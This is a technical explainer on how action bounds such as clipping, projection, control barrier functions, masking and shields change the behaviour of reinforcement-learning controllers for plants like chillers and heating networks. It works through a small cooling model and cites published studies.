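# What clipping and safety layers do to reinforcement-learning controllers

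## Learned controllers and the gap between requested and executed actions

A controller reads measurements from a physical system and sets the system's inputs to keep some quantity, such as temperature or speed, where people want it. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, whether it is a chemical reactor, a drone or an office block's cooling equipment. Most industrial controllers follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. For a reinforcement-learning controller, a learning algorithm develops the rule from data. The algorithm tries out inputs, or uses a record of earlier ones, and adjusts the rule to favour inputs that scored well on a numerical measure of performance.

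Few plants run a learned controller without limits on its actions. An operator may cap a pump's flow, or a separate program may continuously work out which inputs are safe and replace any that aren't. When a limit changes an action, the plant receives a different input from the one the controller computed. Hand-written controllers face the same limits, but a learned controller's parameters were usually learned on a plant that carried out its commands in full, and they may still be changing while the limits are in force.

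### State, action, reward and policy

A plant with one temperature and one input is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Let x be the temperature in degrees above the set point (the target value), and let u be the cooling power, which can take any value from 0 to 20. Time advances in steps, and the temperature one step later, x', is

x' = 0.9x + 3 - 0.5u

Nine-tenths of any excess carries over to the next step, incoming heat adds 3 degrees, and each unit of cooling power removes half a degree.

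The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the plant at a given step, here just x. The *action* is the input, here u. Real plants need more numbers for both. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that ran the chiller plants of a university and of a mixed-use commercial building. Its state had 50 measurements, and its action had 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of chillers in use. Each step lasted five minutes.

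After each step the learner receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy the plant consumed during the five-minute step. The small plant's reward is -x², so being 2 degrees off in either direction gives a reward of -4. Using cooling power carries no penalty.

The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying each reward once for every step between it and the present. The small plant uses 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead has about 35% of its original weight. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that discounting keeps the total finite when the process never ends and favours quick results. It also gives a conversion by which a factor of 0.9 amounts to looking about ten steps ahead.

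The choice of discount factor matters for slow plants. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The controller acted every 180 seconds, while electricity prices followed a daily cycle. By Murphy's conversion, a horizon of one day, or 480 steps, corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.998. The controller did not exploit the price swings, and Lademann and colleagues list the discount factor among the likely reasons. Luo and colleagues dropped discounting and averaged power use over a fixed look-ahead, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand.

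A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, a rule for how the plant moves from one state to the next, a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state and action must contain everything that bears on what happens next. The small plant meets this condition exactly, but real plants meet it roughly at best. In the Darmstadt factory, three temperature sensors per storage tank are not enough to determine how much heat the tank holds, because the water settles in layers.

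The *policy* is the learned rule that turns the state into an action. For the small plant, take

u = 6 + x

as a stand-in for a policy that some algorithm learned from experience with x between -2 and 2. Over that range its output runs from 4 to 8. Putting it into the plant equation gives x' = 0.9x + 3 - 0.5(6 + x) = 0.4x, so every step removes 60% of the excess. The plant comes to rest at x = 0, where u = 6 and the cooling removes exactly the 3 degrees that the incoming heat adds. From a start 2 degrees too warm, the first steps look like this:

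| Step | x | u | Cost x² | Cost after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.64 | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 6.32 | 0.102 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 6.128 | 0.016 | 0.012 |

Summed over all future steps, the last column comes to 4.67.

### How a critic improves a policy

The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward, or here cost, that follows from it under a given policy. For the small plant, the value of x is x² / (1 - 0.9 × 0.16), or about 1.168x². A learning algorithm usually has no equation for the plant, so it estimates values from experience. The learned estimate is called the *critic*. A critic may estimate either the value of a state or the value q(x, u) of taking action u in state x and following the policy afterwards.

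Many critics learn by comparing their own successive estimates. Suppose the critic estimates the future cost at 6 for x = 2 and at 1 for x = 0.8. The plant moves from 2 to 0.8, and the step costs 4. The step cost plus the discounted estimate for the new state is 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9, so the old estimate of 6 looks too high and the algorithm lowers it part of the way toward 4.9. The difference of -1.1 is the *temporal-difference error*. After enough steps, the estimates for x = 2 and x = 0.8 settle at 4.67 and 0.748, which are consistent because 4 + 0.9 × 0.748 = 4.67. The critic learns about the plant only from the recorded steps, so its estimates apply only to the plant and policy that produced those steps.

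An *actor-critic method* trains a policy (the actor) and a critic together. At x = 1, the policy sets u = 7, the next temperature is 0.4, and an accurate critic estimates the total cost as 1 + 0.9 × 1.168 × 0.4², or about 1.17. Near u = 7, that estimate falls by 0.42 per extra unit of cooling, so the algorithm changes the policy's parameters to give more cooling at x = 1. At x = -1, the slope has the opposite sign, so the algorithm reduces the cooling. Repeated updates steepen the policy from 6 + x towards 6 + 1.8x, which would bring the plant to its set point in a single step. The stand-in policy therefore works adequately but is not optimal, like most learned policies.

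Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, state the general rule. For a policy π with parameters θ that gives one definite action per state, the direction of improvement is

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇π(x) · ∇q(x, u) ]

Here J is the expected return, the discounted sum of rewards, and E is an average over the states the policy visits. The first factor measures how the action changes with the parameters, and the second measures how the estimated value changes with the action. The second factor is informative only if a small change in the action affects the plant.

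The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that actor-critic methods dominate research on continuous control of industrial processes, and that a gap persists between success in simulation and use in industry. Luo and colleagues used a learned value estimate without a policy network. At every step, their system scored up to 100,000 candidate actions and chose the best, except when it occasionally explored. They found it difficult to build a network whose outputs would satisfy all of the plant's constraints.

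*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) distinguishes *on-policy* methods, which need data that the current policy generated, from *off-policy* methods, which can also learn from data that other policies generated. In principle, an off-policy method can therefore start from the logs of a plant's old controller. Luo and colleagues had most of a year of such logs but got little from them. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings never changed, and the networks learned to predict from the state without using the action. The team eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although the old logs were about ten times larger.

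### Requested and executed actions

When a limit is placed between the policy and the plant, there are two actions at every step. The *requested action* is the policy's output before any limit applies. The *executed action* is what reaches the plant. The difference between them is the *correction*, which is zero whenever the limit leaves the request unchanged.

Papers use various names for the requested and executed actions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who work on drones, call them "uncertified" and "certified" inputs, and Markgraf and colleagues call them unsafe and safe actions. Those names suit a component that computes safety, but they fit less well when an operator has capped a pump at 80% because it rattles, since a request for 85% may be safe. The terms "requested" and "executed" don't imply that either action was the right one.

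A *bound* is any limit on the executed action. It can be an *operator cap*, which is a fixed upper or lower limit that a person sets on one control variable. It can also come from a *safety layer*, a component between the policy and the plant that corrects disallowed actions by one of several methods. The simplest way to handle a request outside the allowed range is *clipping*, which sets the variable to the nearest end of the range.

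Action limits can create a gap between the requested and executed actions only if they are applied after the controller makes its request. In the system of Luo and colleagues, the controller chose among candidate actions that already satisfied its list of limits, so those limits affected which action it requested. The building's management system then ran further safety checks and could modify the action before it reached the equipment.

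### Who sets bounds, and why

Some bounds come from the equipment. The manufacturer of the two combined heat and power units in the Darmstadt factory specifies a mean runtime of at least three hours and a return-water temperature of at most 65 °C. Frequent starts wear the units out, and the learned controller's designers included the minimum runtime as a rule restricting its available actions. In Luo and colleagues' chiller plants, a chiller could switch on or off no more than once every two hours.

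Maintenance changes the limits. Scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. While a unit is out of service, the plant can supply less cooling, so someone has to lower the corresponding limit and remember to raise it afterwards.

Operators and facility managers also add limits. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 constraints on actions, some of which depended on values chosen by facility managers, and another 24 on measured quantities. The managers had never had to write down their knowledge in this form. Some limits that looked sensible individually left no permitted action when combined, and control of the plant then reverted to the old rules. In other cases, the limits barred the new controller from actions the old one was already taking, so the team relaxed those limits.

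Operators may also distrust a learned controller. The one in Darmstadt kept the heat storage permanently active, switched it often between charging and discharging, and never started the second heat and power unit. The rule-based controller behaved quite differently, and Lademann and colleagues warn that such unfamiliar patterns may reduce operators' acceptance. Operators would have had reason to be wary, because the learned controller's advantage in simulation did not appear on the real network. In 90 days of simulation, it had beaten the rule-based controller on both operating cost and supply temperature. In three days on the real network, its supply temperature fell short of the target by 3.5 degrees on their measure, against 1.1 for the rule-based controller, and its operating cost was slightly higher. The two real runs started from different conditions, so the comparison is rough.

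How operators act on their distrust of a controller is better known from an older technology, predictive control, which computes its moves from a model of the plant. In *Switching off*, Boder, a consultant on advanced process control, describes an optimiser at an oil refinery that had stood idle for a long time. Operators had gradually narrowed the permitted ranges of flows, temperatures and pressures until it had nothing left to adjust. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. This is one practitioner's experience and doesn't involve learned policies, but there is no obvious reason why operators would restrict a neural network less. It also suggests that a bound in a real plant is often the result of many small decisions, and that nobody may remember the reasons for them.

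### A frozen policy and a policy that goes on learning

The same cap on the same plant can pose two quite different problems, depending on whether the policy still changes.

In one case, the bound is added after training, once the engineers have frozen the policy's parameters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe this as the usual practice with safety layers, where designers build the controller without regard to the layer and add the layer at the end. The bound changes the executed action and the plant's behaviour but not the policy's rule, which for the small plant remains u = 6 + x whatever the cap. The Darmstadt trial was largely of this kind. When the temperature of the buffer tank left its permitted range, a fallback mechanism gave control to the old rules until the temperature returned to that range, and the policy learned nothing from the episode.

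In the other case, the policy learns while the bound is in force. Its training data come from a bounded plant, so the bound affects the policy's parameters as well as its executed actions. Luo and colleagues retrained their value estimates every day on data up to the day before, so anything the building's safety checks altered could affect the next day's decisions. Designers can treat the bound as part of the plant during training, or they can build it into the policy.

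Some plants move from one case to the other. A frozen policy may run under a cap for a month before an engineer retrains it on that month's logs. The cap then influences what the policy learns.

### The small plant with a cap

Suppose the operator of the small plant now limits cooling power to 4. When the plant is at rest at x = 0, the policy requests 6, the executed action is 4, and the correction is 2. In training, the policy's requests ranged from 4 to 8, so the new limit overrides the policy at every temperature in the training range except x = -2, where the policy requests 4.

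Whoever answers for the plant now has four things to find out:

1. Where does the plant go? The policy comes from experience between -2 and 2 degrees, and nothing guarantees that the capped plant stays there.
2. Do the value estimates hold? The figure of 1.168x² belongs to a plant that receives every request in full.
3. What can a policy in training still learn? At x = 0, requests for 5, 6 and 12 all reach the plant as 4.
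4. Does the controller keep pushing? The policy may go on requesting more than the cap allows for as long as the cap is in place, and all of that pressure is waiting when the operator lifts it.

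## Choosing how to impose the bound

The only sensible way to apply the operator's cap on the small plant is to send the plant 4 whenever the policy requests more than 4. Plants with more inputs, or with limits on temperature instead of cooling power, can be bounded in several ways. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts the published methods by how they handle a disallowed action. A safety layer can move it to the closest allowed action, replace it with a different one, or remove it from the options before the policy chooses. The methods differ in how much knowledge of the plant they require beforehand and in what they can guarantee.

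### Clipping

For a control variable with lower limit l and upper limit h, clipping is

v = min(max(u, l), h)

where u is the requested value and v the executed one. With several variables, the same formula applies to each of them separately. Clipping needs no model of the plant, meaning no formula or program that predicts what the plant will do. It guarantees that every executed value lies in its range, and nothing else.

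Because clipping treats each variable alone, the other settings stay where the policy put them, even if the policy chose them to go with the one that has changed. Suppose two pumps should together deliver a flow of 10, and the second pump prefers to run at 4. The cost of a pair of settings is

(u1 + u2 - 10)² + 0.1(u2 - 4)²

The policy outputs (6, 4), which has zero cost. If the operator then caps the first pump at 4, clipping changes the action to (4, 4), the total flow drops to 8, and the cost rises to 4. A controller that accounted for the cap would recompute u2. With u1 fixed at 4, the cost is (u2 - 6)² + 0.1(u2 - 4)², which is lowest at u2 = 12.8/2.2, or about 5.82. The second pump then makes up nearly all of the missing flow, and the cost falls to about 0.36, one eleventh of the cost under clipping.

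A frozen policy network cannot make that second choice unless it takes the cap as an input and was trained with various caps. A controller that scores candidate actions can do it easily. The engineer deletes the candidates with u1 above 4, and the search finds the best remaining pair. Luo and colleagues' chiller-plant controller used this kind of search.

### Projection onto a joint limit

Some limits tie variables together. Two chillers on one electrical supply can each be within their own range while their combined load is too high. Clipping has no answer to this, since neither setting is out of range by itself. Projection executes the allowed action that lies closest to the request:

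minimise ½‖v - u‖² over v, subject to Av ≤ b

Here u is now the whole list of requested settings, ‖v - u‖ is the straight-line distance between u and v, and each row of Av ≤ b is one linear limit, such as v1 + v2 ≤ 6. This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a squared objective and linear limits, which standard solvers handle quickly. If each variable only has its own separate range, projection gives the same answer as clipping, so projecting onto separate ranges would not have helped with the two pumps.

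The limits, and therefore A and b, may change with the state of the plant. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe action set is convex, meaning that every mixture of two allowed actions is also allowed. The closest allowed action is then unique. Without convexity, a request can be equally close to two different allowed actions, and a tiny change in the request can switch the executed action from one to the other. When the true set is not convex, engineers usually work with a convex region inside it, even though this rules out some safe actions.

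Projection guarantees that the executed action satisfies the limits as written, if any action does. In practice, Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave the solver with no solution, so even projection needs a backup action.

### The closest allowed action and the best one

Take two settings with the cost

(u1 - 6)² + 9(u2 - 4)²

and the joint limit u1 + u2 ≤ 6. The best action without the limit is (6, 4), which exceeds the limit by 4. Projection takes 2 off each setting and executes (4, 2), at a cost of 4 + 36 = 40. But a given error in u2 costs nine times as much as the same error in u1, so most of the reduction should come from u1. The cheapest allowed action is (2.4, 3.6), at a cost of 12.96 + 1.44 = 14.4. At that point, a little more of either setting would save the same amount, 7.2 per unit, so there is nothing to gain from trading one for the other.

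Projection gives a poor result here because it measures distance in the units of the settings, which are unrelated to cost. If the distance weighted squared differences in u2 nine times as heavily as those in u1, projection would also give (2.4, 3.6). Expressing one flow in litres per minute instead of litres per second likewise changes which action is closest. Choosing how to scale the variables is therefore part of designing a projection.

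Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, worked out what this means for Q-learning. That algorithm learns only a critic q(x, u), here an estimate of cost, and its policy is simply to take the action with the lowest estimate. An engineer can add a limit to it in two ways. One is to find the action with the lowest estimate overall and project it onto the safe action set:

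v = the allowed action closest to argmin q(x, u)

The other is to search only the safe action set:

v = argmin q(x, u) over allowed u

Searching the allowed set for the action with the lowest q gives the best allowed policy, if q is correct for every allowed action in every state that has one. A better allowed policy would have to choose an allowed action with a lower q in some state, but the search already picks the lowest. Projection gives the same result whenever the overall minimum is allowed. Otherwise the result may differ, and in the example above projection's cost is almost three times as high.

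To be correct, q must include future costs calculated with the limit applied at later steps too. If the algorithm learned q before the limit was imposed, q is based on unrestricted later actions and may rank the currently allowed actions wrongly. An algorithm that learned under the limit, however, has no data on disallowed actions, so its cost estimates for them may be far too low. The overall minimum of q may then be at a disallowed action only because of an estimation error, and projection would select the allowed action nearest to it.

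Gros and colleagues say that the loss from projection depends on the problem, but they do not measure how large it usually is. For policy networks, they keep the projection and correct the gradient that passes through it.

### Limits on the state need a prediction

An operator can check a limit on cooling power against the request directly. A limit on temperature says nothing about a request until someone predicts what the request will do. Suppose the small plant must stay at or below x = 2. Its equation gives 0.9x + 3 - 0.5u ≤ 2 for the next step, or

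u ≥ 2 + 1.8x

The model has turned a limit on the state into a limit on the action, which clipping or projection can enforce. At x = 2 the plant needs at least 5.6 units of cooling. If the incoming heat can reach 3.5 degrees per step instead of 3, it needs at least 6.6, and a safety layer designed for 3 will let the plant overheat. A guarantee about the state therefore depends on the model. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the model may be much simpler than the plant, but its range of predictions has to cover everything the plant can do, and the measurement error has to stay within a known bound.

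Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned the prediction from data. Data-centre cooling was one of the applications they had in mind. Let c(x) be the quantity to keep below a limit C. A small neural network g(x) estimates how strongly each control variable affects that quantity, and the prediction for the next step is

c(x) + g(x)·u

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Since the prediction is linear in the action, the projection has a closed form, as long as no more than one limit is binding at a time:

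λ = max(0, (c(x) + g·u - C) / (g·g))

v = u - λg

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. Subtracting λg moves the action in the direction that reduces the quantity fastest, just far enough for the prediction to equal the limit. With u1 + u2 ≤ 6 and the request (6, 4), the overshoot is 4, g is (1, 1) and g·g is 2. So λ is 2 and the executed action is (4, 2), as before. With several limits, the layer computes a λ for each and applies only the largest correction. If two limits bind at once, the corrected action can still violate one of them.

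The prediction has no term for changes that happen whatever the action is. With no cooling, the predicted temperature stays constant, whereas the small plant warms by 3 degrees from its set point. An engineer would have to add the missing term. Suppose the term has been added and the policy tries u = 3 at x = 2 during training. The predicted temperature is 3.3, the overshoot is 1.3 and g is -0.5, so λ = 1.3/0.25 = 5.2. The executed action is 3 + 2.6 = 5.6, the minimum that the plant equation requires.

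Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which the learner moved a ball or a spaceship around a walled space. With the layer, the learner stayed within the walls in all ten training runs of every task, while learners that only received a penalty near the walls crossed them many times. In pre-training, holding a single random action throughout each episode made the network's predictions more accurate but the safety layer less effective than choosing a new random action at every step. Low prediction error on an old plant log is therefore weak evidence that the layer will correct actions properly. Their own data came from purely random actions, which few plant operators would allow, although they present the method as suitable for arbitrary logs.

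### Why one safe step is not enough

The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues is designed to prevent a violation only at the next step. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that such a layer does not ensure that an allowed action will exist afterwards.

Suppose the small plant's temperature x must again stay at or below 2, and its cooling power can rise by at most 1 unit per step. The temperature is 0.5, the power is 3, and the policy requests 3 again. The next temperature will be 0.45 + 3 - 1.5 = 1.95, so a one-step check allows the request. At the following step, the power can be at most 4, so the lowest temperature any available action can reach is 1.755 + 3 - 2 = 2.755, which is above the bound.

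Dalal and colleagues argue that correcting over one or a few steps is enough in the systems they have in mind, given some slack in the limit. In the ball tasks, the layer began to correct at 0.1 from the boundary of a space 1 unit wide. Such slack may work well, but someone has to choose its size, and the one-step calculation doesn't help with that.

Gros and colleagues formally distinguish actions that respect the limit now from actions that keep it possible to respect the limit at every later time. Only a set of the second kind should be called a safe action set, and it is usually much harder to compute. One way to find one is through an *invariant set*, a region of states in which some available action always keeps the plant inside the region. For the small plant with cooling up to 20, the region x ≤ 2 is invariant because 5.6 units of cooling are enough even at its edge. If the cooling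 power can only rise slowly, the region is no longer invariant, because whether the plant can stay inside depends on the current power level as well as the temperature.

### Predictive filters and barrier functions

A *predictive safety filter* deals with later steps by planning them. At every step it solves

minimise ‖v₀ - u‖² over a plan v₀, v₁, ..., v_(H-1)

subject to three requirements. The predicted states follow the model, all states and actions on the way respect their limits, and the state after H steps lies in a *terminal set*, an invariant set in which a known, simple controller can hold the plant indefinitely.

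In the example with slowly rising power, a suitable terminal set contains the states where the temperature is at most 2 and the latest power is at least 4.6. From any of these states, the power can rise to 5.6 at the next step, which keeps the temperature at or below 2, so the next state is also in the set. With a two-step plan, the filter calculates that the first action must be at least 3.79 and raises the request from 3 to about 3.8. The temperature goes to 1.55 and then, with the power at 4.8, to just under 2. The correction is small and comes one step earlier than any one-step layer would have made it.

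The filter applies only the first action of its plan, then computes a new plan at the next step. If the solver then finds no solution, the filter follows the rest of the last plan that worked, since that plan ends in the terminal set. For plants with disturbances, robust versions predict a set of possible states and require all of them to stay within the limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that predictive filters tend to need more computing while the plant runs than other safety layers, but less preparation. The computing load is a concern on a drone, but on a chiller plant that acts every five minutes, it matters much less than the quality of the model.

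A *control barrier function* does more of the work in advance. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the allowed region and zero at its edge, and the safety layer requires

dh/dt ≥ -α(h)

where α is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. The margin may shrink quickly in the middle of the region but not at all at the edge. If the action enters the plant's equations linearly, this is one more linear limit on the action, and the projection remains a quadratic program.

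The small plant moves in steps. If the margin is h = 2 - x and may shrink by no more than half per step, the requirement becomes u ≥ 4 + 0.8x. The table compares this requirement with the one-step limit.

| x | Least cooling, one-step limit | Least cooling, barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The two requirements are the same at the edge, but the barrier slows the approach to it. The trained policy, u = 6 + x, meets both requirements for every x between -2 and 2, so neither would correct it.

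Finding a valid barrier function h is difficult, and Krasowski and colleagues report that the effort can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The plant may also be unable to supply the action the barrier requires. For example, when the power is at 3 and can rise by only 1 unit, this barrier requires 4.4 at x = 0.5, but the plant can deliver only 4. For a barrier to work in that case, its state must include the power level.

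### Replacement by a fallback action

Replacement is a cruder method. The safety layer executes a request if a check confirms that it is safe, and otherwise executes a fallback. The fallback may be a fixed action, the output of a simple trusted controller, or a random choice from the safe action set. This method needs a way to check a single request and one action that is sure to be safe in each state. It doesn't have to find the closest allowed action or describe the whole allowed set, so it suits plants where those calculations would take too long.

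Plants with a learned controller often already have a fallback: the rules the controller replaced. Luo and colleagues and the Darmstadt team both used theirs. In Darmstadt, the old rules took over only after the tank temperature had left its range, so they could only correct violations. Preventing them requires switching earlier, which Dalal and colleagues describe doing in a data centre by setting the trigger temperature below the operator's actual limit. A predictive check does the same with less guesswork about the margin.

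Replacing an unsafe action with a fallback ignores anything sensible in the policy's request and can turn a small violation into a large correction. At x = 2, the small plant needs 5.6 units of cooling to stay within the upper limit. If the policy requests 5.5, projection raises it to 5.6. A fallback of full cooling applies 20 units and drives the temperature to -5.2, which satisfies the upper limit but controls the temperature very badly.

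Researchers disagree on how far a safety layer should move an unsafe request. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Shao and others, similar to projection, that samples actions near the request and executes the closest safe one, using the fallback only if none of the samples is safe. They also report that Fisac and others argue for steering as far from danger as possible, because real plants deviate from their models. Tests by Krasowski and colleagues give some support to the concern about staying close to the request. Projection tends to leave the plant at the edge of the allowed region, where few actions are allowed at the next step, and several disallowed requests in a row can leave almost no allowed actions.

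### Removing actions before the policy chooses

*Masking* restricts the policy's choice instead of correcting it. It works best when the action is a choice from a short list, such as how many chillers to run. Suppose a policy gives one, two and three chillers the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one chiller would be too few. Masking sets the first probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. If the controller ranks actions by estimated cost, masking means taking the allowed action with the lowest estimate. This is the same as searching the allowed set in Gros and colleagues' result, and the same condition on the estimates applies.

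Masking requires knowing the whole allowed set before the policy acts, whereas replacement only has to check one request. This matters little with a handful of options but is a serious obstacle with continuous settings, for which Krasowski and colleagues found no earlier masking method. They proposed rescaling the policy's output range to fit the allowed range. If the full range is 0 to 20 and the allowed range is 5 to 15, a request u becomes v = 5 + 0.5u. This changes every request except 10, even those already allowed. The small plant's policy requests 6 at the set point and would get 8. A policy trained with the rescaling can learn to request 2 to get 6, but a frozen policy cannot, so using this form of masking with one is a mistake.

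A *shield* is a safety layer that a program builds from a formal specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build one from a set of rules and a model of the plant. The rules are written in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, next or eventually. The model is coarse and has finitely many states, but it must cover everything the real plant might do. From these, the program sets up a game in which the controller picks actions and the environment picks the worst outcome the model permits. Solving the game identifies the states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows an action only if every possible outcome is one of these states.

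The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw off between 0 and 1, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres. A one-step check would let the valve open at 97. The game had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

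Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, relative to the coarse model, the shield is correct and forbids only what it must. An unnecessarily crude model makes the shield stricter than it needs to be. Krasowski and colleagues restrict the method to small sets of discrete states, since the effort of building the shield grows exponentially with the number of states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also builds the shield offline and enforces it at run time, and it shrinks the model by keeping only the features relevant to the safety rule. Its users also choose a probability threshold for the shield to enforce, so the guarantee is probabilistic.

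A shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of allowed actions, or sit after the policy and correct disallowed actions. A shield placed after the policy works with a frozen policy that has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy output a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. This preserves more of the policy's ranking than a single fixed fallback does.

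*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares the two positions on tasks that include an oil pump and a voltage converter. Policies with the shield in front did better, but they had trained with the shield, while the others received theirs only after training. The paper's explanation is that a policy trained without restrictions may rely on a strategy that the shield forbids. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence about when to add a shield rather than where to put it.

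Shields can also handle limits that depend on history, such as the valve rule, where whether the valve may close depends on how long it has been open, and the two-hour switching limit on Luo and colleagues' chillers. The shield has to track the time since the last switch, and a policy that trains with the shield should receive this information too. Otherwise, the shield will sometimes allow an action and sometimes block it even though the policy's inputs are the same.

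Limits that depend on history can also interfere less with learning than fixed ones. Chen (2023), in *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation*, gives the example of a robot with a faulty motor that must not turn right twice in succession. The robot can still try a right turn in any state it can reach by another move, so it can discover the best policy for an unrestricted robot. A rule that always forbids an action in a given state removes that possibility. Chen can tell in advance whether a rule preserves the optimum only if the environment is deterministic and fully known, which most plants are not. The result is also of limited use if the rule stays in force after training, because the best unrestricted policy may keep selecting actions the rule forbids.

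### What speaks for each option

Krasowski and colleagues made the most direct comparison of replacement, projection and masking. With each method, they trained five algorithms, ten times each, to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated two-dimensional drone steady. All three methods used the same set of safe states and kept the plant inside it, while learners trained without a bound let it leave even late in training. On the drone task, replacement with a random safe action earned the highest average reward and needed the least intervention. The researchers found replacement the easiest method to implement for continuous settings, and they advise against projection unless a barrier function or predictive controller already exists.

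That advice applies to policies that learn under the bound. Random replacement is appealing partly because it makes the learner try a wide range of safe actions, which does nothing for a frozen policy. A study of multi-energy management systems by Ceusters and others, cited by Krasowski and colleagues, found that replacement by a failsafe action did better than random replacement. The benchmark tasks were also small and fast, with no operator caps and no slow heat storage like that of a real cooling plant.

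For a frozen policy, the case for projection is stronger than the benchmark suggests, because projection changes requests as little as possible and so keeps the plant near the behaviour that engineers have already observed. It needs sensible scaling of the variables and a fallback for when the solver fails. For a cap on one variable, clipping has the same effect without a solver, as long as the other settings do not have to compensate. If they do, as with the two pumps, the controller should choose them again with the cap in place. Controllers that search over a learned cost estimate can do this with little extra computation, and they should search the allowed set directly if the estimate is accurate there.

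Replacement is a good choice when a trusted controller is already installed and the policy will rarely reach the limit. If the policy reaches it often, the plant will spend much of its time under the fallback controller or switching between the two. Masking suits equipment that runs in stages or is either on or off. A shield is worth building when the rules involve timing and there are few relevant states. For a temperature limit on a plant that responds slowly, the layer has to predict several steps ahead, so a predictive filter is the natural choice if someone can supply a model and a realistic estimate of its errors.

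A plant can combine several of these methods. A mask could enforce the chillers' minimum running times, a projection could enforce the limit on their shared electrical supply, and the old rules could take over when the mask and projection leave no acceptable action.

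## Predicting where the plant goes when a trained policy is bounded

When a bound corrects a frozen policy's action, the next state changes. The policy responds to that new state, and the bound may then correct that response too. A correction too small to matter in one step can therefore gradually move the plant into states that the policy did not encounter in training.

From the policy's side, a bound looks like a change in the plant. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a *transition-dynamics shift* when the same state and the same selected action lead to a different next state. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the bounded plant as a decision process of its own. If φ(x, u) is the action that the safety layer executes when the policy requests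 u in state x, the new process has the transition probabilities

P_φ(x' | x, u) = P(x' | x, φ(x, u))

Their paper proves that a sufficiently permissive safety layer need not reduce performance, but the proof covers only policies that are optimal in the bounded process, so it does not apply to a policy that engineers fitted to the original process and froze before adding the bound.

### The capped path of the small plant

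With cooling power capped at 4, the small plant follows x' = 0.9x + 1 whenever the policy requests more than 4, which it does at every temperature above -2. Starting from the set point, the temperature after t steps is

x = 10(1 - 0.9^t)

| Step | x | Requested | Executed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 7.9 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 8.71 | 4 | 4.71 |
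| 10 | 6.51 | 12.51 | 4 | 8.51 |
| At rest | 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The plant leaves the training range of -2 to 2 at the third step and stays outside it as long as the cap and the load don't change. At the first step, the cap removes 2 units of cooling, which warms the plant by only 1 degree. But nine-tenths of that degree remains at the next step, when the cap removes the same amount of cooling again, and the warming accumulates until it reaches 10 degrees.

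By the same arithmetic, a cap of 5.9 raises the resting temperature by half a degree, even though it corrects the first request by only 0.1. At the load of 3 degrees per step, the plant comes to rest inside the training range only if the cap is at least 5.6.

### What a neural policy may do outside its training range

The stand-in policy u = 6 + x is a formula, so its output at x = 10 is known. A neural network that learned the same rule between -2 and 2 might output almost anything at 10, because no training example constrained it there. Three networks could agree perfectly in training and then behave as follows above x = 2:

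- One continues along the line 6 + x.
- One levels off at 8.
- One bends downwards, so that its output is 10 - x and reaches zero at x = 10.

While the cap stays at 4, the first two produce the same plant behaviour, because requests for 16 and 8 are both reduced to 4. With the downward-bending network, the temperature passes 6 at the ninth step and the request falls below 4. From then on the cap no longer changes the request, and the network reduces the cooling as the plant warms. Above x = 10 it requests none, and the plant settles at x = 30. An operator who watched only the corrections would have seen them shrink to zero shortly before the worst of the warming.

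Lifting the cap may not help either. Without a cap, the plant with the downward-bending network follows x' = 1.4x - 2 between x = 2 and x = 10, so it cools if it starts below 5 and warms if it starts above 5. The capped plant passes 5 at the seventh step, so the temperature returns to the set point if the operator lifts the cap after six steps, but still goes to 30 if the operator lifts it after seven. Running the uncapped plant from its usual starting points would not have revealed this flaw.

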